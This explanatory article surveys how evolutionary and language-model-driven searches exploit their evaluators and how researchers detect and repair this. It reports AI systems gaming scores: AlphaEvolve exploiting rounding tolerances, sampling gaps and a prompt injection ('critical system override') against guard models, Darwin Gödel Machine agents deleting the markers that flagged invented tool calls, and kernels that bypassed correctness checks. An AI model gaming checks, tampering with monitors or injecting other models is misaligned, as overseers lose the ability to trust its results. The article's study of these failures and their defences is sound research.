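Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with the network varied widely across the original fooling images. For each of ten classes, they took the most and least representative of five images produced by separate evolutionary runs. People choosing among four labels agreed with the network well above chance on the most representative images and below chance on the least representative. Two runs for the same class can produce a recognisable penguin and a meaningless pattern. The classifier's confidence can be near its maximum for both, so someone has to look at the images to find the recognisable ones.

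### Later classifiers

Image classifiers have become much more accurate since 2014, but they are still not robust to this kind of search. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the ImageNet experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. With the original settings, CPPN images reached a median confidence of 91% on AlexNet, 52% on ResNet-50 and 79% on ViT-B/16. Static, which had worked poorly on AlexNet, reached 95% on ViT-B/16.

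Gupta and colleagues also showed that the search can be very simple. Their method starts with a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was between 97% and 99.6% on the three networks, with less than 4% of the pixels altered.

Retraining with a fooling class again gave partial protection. It cut ResNet-50's median confidence in static images from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the one-pixel method, with three times as many attempts, still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks. CPPN images still reached 84% on the retrained AlexNet, compared with 11.7% in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only each network's final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. Full retraining might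 therefore protect the later classifiers better. The newest of the three designs dates from 2020, so the results do not cover the most recent image models.

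## AlphaEvolve: program search scored by code

A few lines of code can check whether two circles overlap, whereas recognising a starfish takes a trained network. For many mathematical problems, the evaluator can therefore be code that people can read and correct. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) pair such evaluators with a language model that generates the candidate programs. A language model can write new statements, while GenProg could only delete, copy or swap existing ones. This lets the search find much better programs, but also subtler ways to exploit the code that scores them.

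### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. An ordinary local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes one edge at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. FunSearch instead changes a program that builds the graph.

AlphaEvolve follows the usual evolutionary loop, with a language model rewriting high-scoring programs from a store. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the graph it builds. For this problem, the score is the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden triangle or cycle.

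In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner explain why it helps to search among programs. Many of the best mathematical objects, including the best graph for this task, have short descriptions in code. The countless mediocre graphs where a local search gets stuck may have none. The same study compares the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
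|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, which improve results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, other context and feedback |

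AlphaEvolve also works on problems outside mathematics. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system made FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster.

### Programs that search

Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with adding an edge to a graph, so a conventional search can try far more graphs for the same money. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this with "search mode", in which each candidate program is itself a search routine. The evaluator runs the routine for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of constructions. The routine can start from the best construction so far, so programs that do well early tend to explore broadly and later ones tend to make fine adjustments.

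This also means the evaluator scores far more constructions than the number of language-model calls suggests. If a thousand programs each try a million constructions, the evaluator has to score a billion. If the programs drew constructions at random, an error that affects one in a hundred million would turn up about ten times. In practice, the programs search for high scores, which should make errors that inflate scores easier to find.

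In generalizer mode, the other main mode, a program has to produce a construction for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. One test was a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but its results were inconsistent for other sizes, which the score didn't measure.

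### Results on 67 problems

The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some solved and some open. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team needed only a day or two for each, often outside its own fields.

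AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve also placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed that such an arrangement existed but had not found one in months of trying. But AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to any of the major conjectures it was tested on. On one problem about sequences of plus and minus signs, it reached a length of 380, while the optimum is 1,160.

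The study covers every problem the team tried, including those it attempted only briefly, whereas Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes. The tally therefore fairly represents how the system did on these problems. But the team chose problems that suited the method, and in most of them the goal is to find an object with a good numerical score.

### Tolerances, sample points and straight lines

Georgiev and colleagues also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in a problem's setup instead of finding genuine solutions. In a blog post of 5 November with the same title as the study, Tao (2025) writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at this. Neither source gives a figure for how often it happened.

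One task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve quickly put many of the points in almost the same place, which made their distances indistinguishable.

The score in the published study divides the discrepancy between the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If points cluster 0.001 apart, their distances may agree to within about 0.001, but dividing by 0.000001 turns that difference into 1,000. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

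A similar problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The score added up how far each pair was from touching, so zero meant success. Rounding errors could have given good scores to nearly parallel cylinders that met extremely far away, so the researchers checked that every contact fell within a cube 100 units wide. For seven cylinders, which earlier work had proved possible, AlphaEvolve brought the total down to about 10⁻²³. For eight, which is probably impossible, it could not get below 0.003, though an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted that result.

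Other exploits relied on conditions that should hold everywhere but that the code checked only at certain points. The team's first problem was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift up to a given size. The overlap is an area under a curve, which the evaluator estimated from the curve's height at a limited number of points. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the curve varies sharply between those points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, for which the area can be calculated exactly as a sum of rectangles.

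A third evaluator measured each graph correctly but filled the gaps between the measurements incorrectly. A large graph with many edges must contain some triangles, and mathematicians had already proved the minimum triangle density for every edge density. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, the researchers had it choose 100 graphs and plotted each one's triangle density against its edge density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and AlphaEvolve had to minimise the area under them. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph has. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and its area came out smaller than the area under the true curve.

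The researchers noticed the error because they knew the right answer. They had told AlphaEvolve only to produce 100 lists of numbers, so it found the exploit without a description of the problem.

The corrected score relies on two facts about the true curve: it never falls as edges are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. Each point gets a horizontal line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right, and the score is the area that lies under all of these lines. That area always includes everything under the true curve, so no choice of graphs can score below the true minimum. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

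### Guards played by cheap language models

In two further experiments, the score depended partly on replies from a language model. The first was a guessing game in which an evolved program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. The program gained 1,000 units for each correct guess, and lost 1 unit for evaluating the function at a point or 10 for asking an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model.

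Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded questions in ways that sometimes made the oracle reveal the function, for instance by repeating the question with the formula in it. The best programs got better at extracting the answer quickly. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the oracle still often gave wrong answers, especially to harder questions. The evolved programs beat versions that made no language-model calls, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

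The second experiment used a logic puzzle that the researchers invented. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard is an angel, who always tells the truth, and another is a devil, who always lies. The third is a gatekeeper, who tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that wrote the questions, chose whom to ask and picked the door. The evaluator ran it on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and the score was the average amount won. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

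Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It asks a guard, in effect, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The devil would lie about the prize and must also lie about what it would say, so the two lies cancel out. But this strategy won only $83 on average, because the cheap models often got such convoluted questions wrong.

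AlphaEvolve then began to vary the wording:

| How the program put the question | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The nested question, plainly worded | $83 |
| The nested question, reworded | $93 |
| The same, after telling the guard to listen carefully | $94 |
| A direct question labelled an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| A request to answer as if the guard were the angel | $98 |
| A claim that a system error required a truthful answer | $103 |
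| A claim that a "critical system override" had suspended the guard's role | $110 |

The generator wrote in its notes that the guards' unreliable answers were the obstacle, and it proposed "prompt injection", which means writing text that makes a language model abandon its original instructions. The first rewordings were arguably honest attempts to make a hard question clearer, but the last ones were no longer attempts to solve the puzzle, since a devil that followed its rules would answer a direct question with a lie.

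The code averaged the winnings correctly. The error came from the language models whose replies determined those winnings. Their replies cost a perfect strategy $27 and gave the maximum to a strategy that works only on guards who can be talked out of their roles. Wording could not have influenced the evaluators for polygons or cylinders in this way. This was a single, rather artificial experiment with deliberately cheap models, and stronger ones might have kept to their roles better. But the score kept rising as the search moved from clearer wording to manipulation, so selection favoured both in the same way.

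### Repairs to the scoring code

Tao recommends replacing rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic. Exact arithmetic works with whole numbers and fractions, so rounding can't affect whether two distances count as equal. Interval arithmetic represents each number by a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors can't go unnoticed. Both tend to be slower. For one problem, the team wrote a fast evaluator with rounded numbers, which they describe as "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions. Exactness can also rule out good candidates. In a problem about points and lines, the team allowed only whole-number coordinates and rational slopes, although some valid configurations cannot take that form.

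A tolerance is safe if a proof shows how small it has to be. In the kissing-number problem, the score was the total overlap between the spheres. When the overlap fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement existed close to the approximate one. They had no such guarantee for the polygons.

Conservative scoring gives credit only for what the evaluator can prove. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of positions, and the evaluator computed the largest shape that could follow it. If the code had checked only those positions, the shape could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The researchers therefore counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. In a three-dimensional version, the best sofa had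 a guaranteed volume of 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84. Even the guaranteed volume was larger than their estimates for the two previous candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

Rechecking the winners lets a search use a fast evaluator without relying on it for the final result. In a problem about polynomials, the team measured each candidate at relatively few points during the search and checked the final ones at more points. This would probably expose a polynomial that had exploited gaps between the original points, but it is not a proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a stricter standard, requiring any mathematical discovery by AI to have a computer-checkable proof or be certified by an expert. For one of the 67 problems, another AI system, AlphaProof, formalized a proof about AlphaEvolve's construction.

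Google Cloud now gives its customers similar advice in *Evaluator implementation patterns*, which tells them to compute scores deterministically and warns, "Don't offload score calculation to the LLM". It also recommends partial credit, because a program that passes four tests out of five is more useful to the search than one that passes none. For the same reason, it suggests enforcing even strict requirements through penalties that grow with the size of the violation.

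Such penalties can be exploited if they are too small, as Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes. Suppose an evaluator scores delivery schedules by the money they save and subtracts $3 for each missed deadline. If missing a deadline saves $5, each miss still raises the score by $2. Google's remedy is to raise the penalty substantially. Similarly, when Georgiev and colleagues packed shapes into a container, they chose a penalty large enough that no arrangement with overlaps could be even locally optimal.

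The same page advises users to fix any random numbers in the evaluator, to run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, and to be suspicious of programs that finish within microseconds, since they have probably hard-coded the answer. It also recommends testing the winners on new data, blocking commands a program could use to tamper with its evaluator, and keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see. Hiding the code makes exploits harder to plan, but the scores still reveal a lot. In an experiment on prime numbers, the researchers hid the evaluation function and said only that it involved number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, the basis of good solutions to that problem, as important.

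### Why more sampling cannot cure a flawed test

If a test sometimes accepts wrong candidates, it may seem that drawing more of them would help. Suppose that 20% of a generator's candidates are correct, and that a pass-or-fail test accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%.

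In this calculation, the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong does not depend on the number of draws. From 100 candidates, the test accepts about 19 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, and from 10,000 it accepts about 1,900 correct ones and 400 wrong ones. In both cases, about 17% of the accepted candidates are wrong. Drawing more candidates only makes it more likely that the test will accept at least one.

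The result is much worse on hard problems. If only 1% of candidates are correct, just 16% of those that pass the same test are correct. If the problem has no solution, every accepted candidate is wrong, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 draws will be accepted. A search for eight touching cylinders with a loose tolerance would have this problem.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), about language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They concluded that accuracy can improve without limit only if the tests are perfect. They also found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

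Improving the test helps. If it accepted 1% of wrong candidates instead of 5%, 96% of the accepted candidates in the first example would be correct. Keeping the original test and adding a second with the same error rates would raise the share to 99% if the two tests' errors were independent, but would leave it at 83% if both were wrong about the same candidates. Rechecking a winner is therefore most useful when the second check works differently from the first.

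These figures assume a pass-or-fail test and independent draws. AlphaEvolve ranks its candidates and generates new ones from the best, so an exploit with a very high score can do more damage than calculated.

### How much the search contributes

AlphaEvolve's results do not show how much of its success comes from evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first was best-of-N selection, in which a language model wrote every program from scratch. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. Every method used models from the same family and a budget of $20 per problem.

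Best-of-N selection matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. They matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two and four problems, respectively, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Both simple methods reached only 438 spheres in the 11-dimensional kissing problem, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected some of the comparisons.

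*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) is more critical of these baselines, noting that they do not consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. They did worse in the three domains it tested. Its own method, which it describes as simpler, was competitive with the evolutionary systems. The choice of search method evidently makes some difference, but the method may not need to be complicated.

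Changing the problem's formulation made a larger difference in one of Gideoni and colleagues' tests. The task was to lower a mathematical bound, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had all reduced it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

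Expert hints also improved results. With a prompt full of advice about packing circles, ShinkaEvolve found the best known bound in all three runs, compared with one run in three when the prompt contained little advice. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar effect with the plus-and-minus sequences. AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 unaided, and 380 only after they suggested a type of pattern to try. They report that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

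Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the people who formulate the problem and write its score. Any search method can also exploit their mistakes. For example, an evaluator that mismeasures irregular functions gives such a function the same impossible score whether evolution or repeated sampling produced it.

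## The Darwin Gödel Machine and kernel search: candidates that reach their own evaluator

The false scores in AlphaEvolve usually came from outputs that the scoring code measured badly. A candidate can also change what the evaluator reads. One of GenProg's candidates did this by deleting the files of correct answers. The risk is greater when the candidate is an agent whose job is to edit files and run programs. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, encountered both problems in 2025, in searches for better coding agents and for faster programs for graphics processors.

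### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. An agent changes its own code, and a benchmark measures whether the new version is better.

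Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the prompts, the tools and the routine that handles the model's replies. The search changes only the code. It starts with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and implements it to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

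Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, and agents with many offspring are less likely to be, but every agent has some chance. This lets the search build on agents that scored worse than their parents. The best agent on one benchmark had two such ancestors.

To save resources, the evaluator tests agents in stages. A new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it shows that it can edit code. On SWE-bench, where agents try to fix real problems in Python projects, the most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in total.

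After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The experiments used models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. The SWE-bench agent was comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed ones. The Polyglot search used only 50 tasks, on which its best agent scored 38.0%. The 30.7% comes from the full benchmark, and part of the difference is probably luck, because the search selected the top scorer on a small set.

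Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on the benchmark that its search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20.0%. These hidden checks are good evidence that the search found real improvements, such as a tool that replaces part of a file instead of overwriting all of it.

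### The false log and the missing markers

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it wrote a report of six passed tests, none of which had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that this false log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later assumed its code changes had passed the tests.

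Sakana AI counts this as hacking the reward function, but the description fits only loosely. The benchmark ran its own tests on the finished code, so a false log could not raise the score. The false log mainly made the agent miss a chance to find its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search of 150 iterations in which the score measured honest tool use. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool calls. If the log was clean, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

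To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scorer flagged the text as an imitated tool call.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem by removing invented tool calls from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. Its code had stopped writing the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The scorer checked for copied markers, so it reported success when there were none, even though the model could still invent test results as freely as before. Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers in "some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one to do so.

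Agent 114 had the top score, so the researchers could not detect the trick from the score alone. They found it through the archive, which records every agent's parent and the exact change between the two. The change that produced agent 114 replaced the markers with a more structured log format, which a hurried reader might have taken for routine tidying. Tracing the fault was manageable with 150 agents and a lineage of two steps. A search with tens of thousands of candidates would need some way to choose which changes to read, and it would make sense to start with those that led to suspiciously perfect scores.

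The researchers had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification. This kind of hacking still occurred, though they report that it was more frequent when the functions were visible. The agents also ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits. This protected the host computer but not the score, because the markers came from code inside the sandbox that the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

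The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and its rules for choosing parents out of the agents' reach, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying agents is itself editable. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants), according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). If descendants inherit an exploit, it could raise the rating of the entire clade.

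### Sakana's kernel search and its correction

Sakana AI had published the other search, the AI CUDA Engineer, three months earlier. It writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, using Nvidia's CUDA platform. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 neural-network operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

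Language models first translate an operation into a working kernel. They are then given up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose faster versions four at a time. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its running time. A kernel that runs in half of PyTorch's time has a speedup of 2.

The report of 20 February 2025 described kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 operations. Their median speedup was 1.52x, and some operations had speedups of 50x or more. Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its checks, which let outsiders test them.

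One of those outsiders, known online as @main_horse, helped to discover that the system had found a way to cheat, according to a copy of Sakana AI's post in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. A "memory exploit" in the evaluation code let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised for the oversight and said it had made the evaluation more robust and would revise its paper and results.

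Two other groups describe a fault of this kind on the same benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that compute nothing as a common exploit. These kernels can pass if the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the correct answer. The evaluation group METR had discarded one implausibly fast result for what it believed was the same reason in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana AI's report. A search for speed will favour such a kernel whenever it appears, because it is faster than a kernel that does the arithmetic.

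Some exploits on KernelBench leave the correctness check intact. *Kevin* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, and the model sometimes copied the PyTorch code instead of writing a kernel. The output was correct, but the model had not done the task. The developers added strict rules against this.

Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues examined the benchmark itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the more than 80 tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the excluded tasks had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer, much as the tolerances could in AlphaEvolve's polygon problem.

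On other tasks, correct kernels scored too high. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The PyTorch version does this inefficiently, and a kernel that exploited the zeros was 51 times as fast. The February report had named this operation as an example of its largest speedups. Another task ends by converting a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, but the list contains only one number, so the output is always 1. A kernel with that value written into it was 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

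Neither kernel gives a wrong answer or tampers with the evaluator. The speedups are real, but they mainly measure how wasteful the original code was. A few such speedups can also distort an average, since a single 124x speedup adds about 0.6 to the mean speedup over 200 tasks.

The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several inputs and starting states and times them in more than one way. It also covers the backward calculations needed for training. On these tasks, the search reached speedups of up to 2.5 times. Some kernels for simple operations lost speed on input sizes the search had not used, so even correct kernels had adapted to the test.

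### Putting the evaluator out of reach

Agent 114 got its false score because its own code supplied the evidence for it. One remedy is to collect the evidence outside the candidate's code. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 machine-learning tasks in which candidate programs can read the training data and test inputs, but the correct answers are in a separate private folder. A candidate writes its predictions to a file, and the evaluator compares them with the answers. In a similar arrangement for the Darwin Gödel Machine, software outside the agent would have had to record each tool call.

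Separation is harder when the candidate includes the code that measures it. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) faced this problem in *Progress over Points* with the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model to a fixed error level as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Each candidate was a complete training program, and the generator could edit any line, so it could make the contest easier by changing the data used for the final check or the error formula.

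Jin and colleagues allowed such edits, but their evaluator overrode them when the program ran by injecting the required training data, validation data, sequence length and error formula. It also blocked changes to the masks that control which words the model can see. A search of about 900 programs reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds. The main change in the best program was to store some large matrices at lower precision.

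This protection also prevents some useful discoveries. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot find a better error formula for training, because the evaluator replaces any formula the candidate proposes. The problem is worse for a self-modifying agent, which cannot improve any part that the designers protect.

Overrides also cover only the parts that someone thought to protect. Neither overrides nor a private answer folder would have helped in the diagonal matrix case, where the evaluator correctly measured a speedup over a poor baseline.

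### Tests the agent never sees

The EvilGenie benchmark of Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents programming problems with editable test files and compared ways to detect exploits. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents. They also monitored the test files for changes and asked language models to judge the finished code. People then reviewed the solutions these methods flagged.

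A solution that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one is suspicious. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI produced 14 such solutions in total. Human review found that seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A rule that automatically flagged all such solutions would have wrongly flagged those four.

The hidden tests also missed some exploits. On the nine problems with flawed tests, one hack from each agent passed both the visible and hidden tests. A few other hacks failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results could not identify them. Missing these failed hacks matters for a study of how often agents cheat, but less for a search, which would give them low scores anyway.

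The file monitor was less informative. It flagged six cases, all from Gemini CLI, and the submitted solution was correct in every one. In most of them, the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to the agent being trained to clean up its own files.

### A second model that reads the code

The judges in EvilGenie read the problem and the finished code, and classified each solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues compared seven models on 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, including 12 cases of hacking. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and GPT-3.5 missed four hacks. On the flawed problems, every judge missed at least two hacks, although people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a hack on those problems.

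Gabor and colleagues found judges more effective than hidden tests, which added little. But apart from spot checks, people reviewed only the solutions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that fooled every method would have counted as honest. The contest problems in EvilGenie are also short. In a METR evaluation on more complex tasks, which Gabor and colleagues cite, the false-alarm rate was 4.6%, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in EvilGenie. The miss rate was 16.7% in both evaluations.

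Vesper, the circle-packing search of Ishibashi and colleagues, puts this kind of judge inside the search loop. After the scoring code evaluates a program, a separate agent reads the program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Vesper bars programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents of new candidates.

The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheaper model than GPT-5.2-Codex, which wrote all the flagged programs. It flagged about twice the share of programs when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, though the difference may be due to chance. It flagged every program with an impossible score, but an exploit with a plausible score would have been harder to notice. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how often the inspector was wrong.

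Inspection also used tokens, so with the stronger model Vesper produced about a quarter fewer programs on the same token budget. Ishibashi and colleagues ran four pairs of conditions that differed only in whether the inspector was active. After they discarded impossible scores, the best result with inspection matched the best result without it in one pair and was lower in the other three. For circle packing, a simple cap on the score was therefore at least as good as a second model.

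In the later kernel search, Lange and colleagues gave language models a more limited role. The generator proposed eight kernels per round, and three models checked them for compilation errors, faulty memory access and numerical mistakes. The four kernels with the most approval went to a graphics processor, where coded tests decided whether they were correct, so a bad kernel that got past the models still had to pass these tests. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time on balanced sets of 30 kernels, so they would have been poor final judges, but using them as a filter raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward calculations.

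### Selection against the inspector

EvilGenie measured its judges' error rates on solutions that had not been selected for getting past those judges. In Vesper, a program needs both a good score and the inspector's approval before the search generates new programs from it. The inspector's approval is effectively part of the score, so the search favours exploits that the inspector misses.

Suppose that 10% of a generator's programs are exploits, and that an inspector catches 95% of them and never rejects a legitimate program. Only about 0.6% of the programs it accepts are exploits. But each new program has a 0.5% chance of being an exploit that gets through, so a search of 1,000 programs would almost certainly accept at least one. If the first one accepted has a high score, the search will favour it as a parent for new programs.

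Its offspring start from code that has already passed inspection, and they share whatever made the inspector miss their parent, so the proportion that gets through may be far higher than 5%. This happened with Ofria's digital organisms when a filter deleted every fast replicator except those that behaved differently when tested.

A language model also reads things that a coded evaluator ignores, such as comments and variable names. Gabor and colleagues note that judges are more vulnerable than hidden tests to prompt injection, which worked on the guards in AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle. If some comments happen to make an exploit look legitimate, selection will keep them even if the generator planned no deception. An inspector closely related to the generator may also share its blind spots, and both of Vesper's models came from the same OpenAI family.

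It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. EvilGenie did not use its judges to select solutions, and Vesper's inspected runs with the stronger model averaged only a few hundred programs each. Researchers could measure the effect with a second inspector that takes no part in selection. If the second inspector flags a growing share of the programs that the first accepts, the search is probably adapting to the first. The fooling images suggest that this could work, since many of them did not fool a network that the search had not used. People would also need to read a sample of the accepted programs, because any exploit that an inspector misses is in a program it did not flag.

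## Stories and software evolved with a language model as the fitness function

Vesper's inspector could reject a program, but code still calculated the score. No code can measure whether a short story is good or dull, so a search for better stories needs either human readers or a model to stand in for them. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes QDAIF, a search in which one language model writes the candidates and another serves as the fitness function. Two years later, a system called MADE applied the idea to software, charts and complicated written instructions.

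### A grid of stories

QDAIF builds on MAP-Elites, the algorithm that kept the best fooling image for each class. Stories have no ready-made classes, so the user chooses a feature that varies between stories and divides its range into bins. For short stories about a spy and a politician, one feature was genre, with 20 bins from romance to horror. A harder version combined genre with how happily the story ends, in a grid of 100 cells.

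Each cell holds at most one text. At every step, the search picks a text from the grid at random and puts it in a prompt with other earlier texts, under a plain heading such as "Here is a random example of". The language model continues the pattern by writing another text of the same sort. The second model then assigns the new text to a cell and scores its quality. The search keeps the new text if the cell is empty or if the new text scores higher than the one already there. The search started from three hand-written examples.

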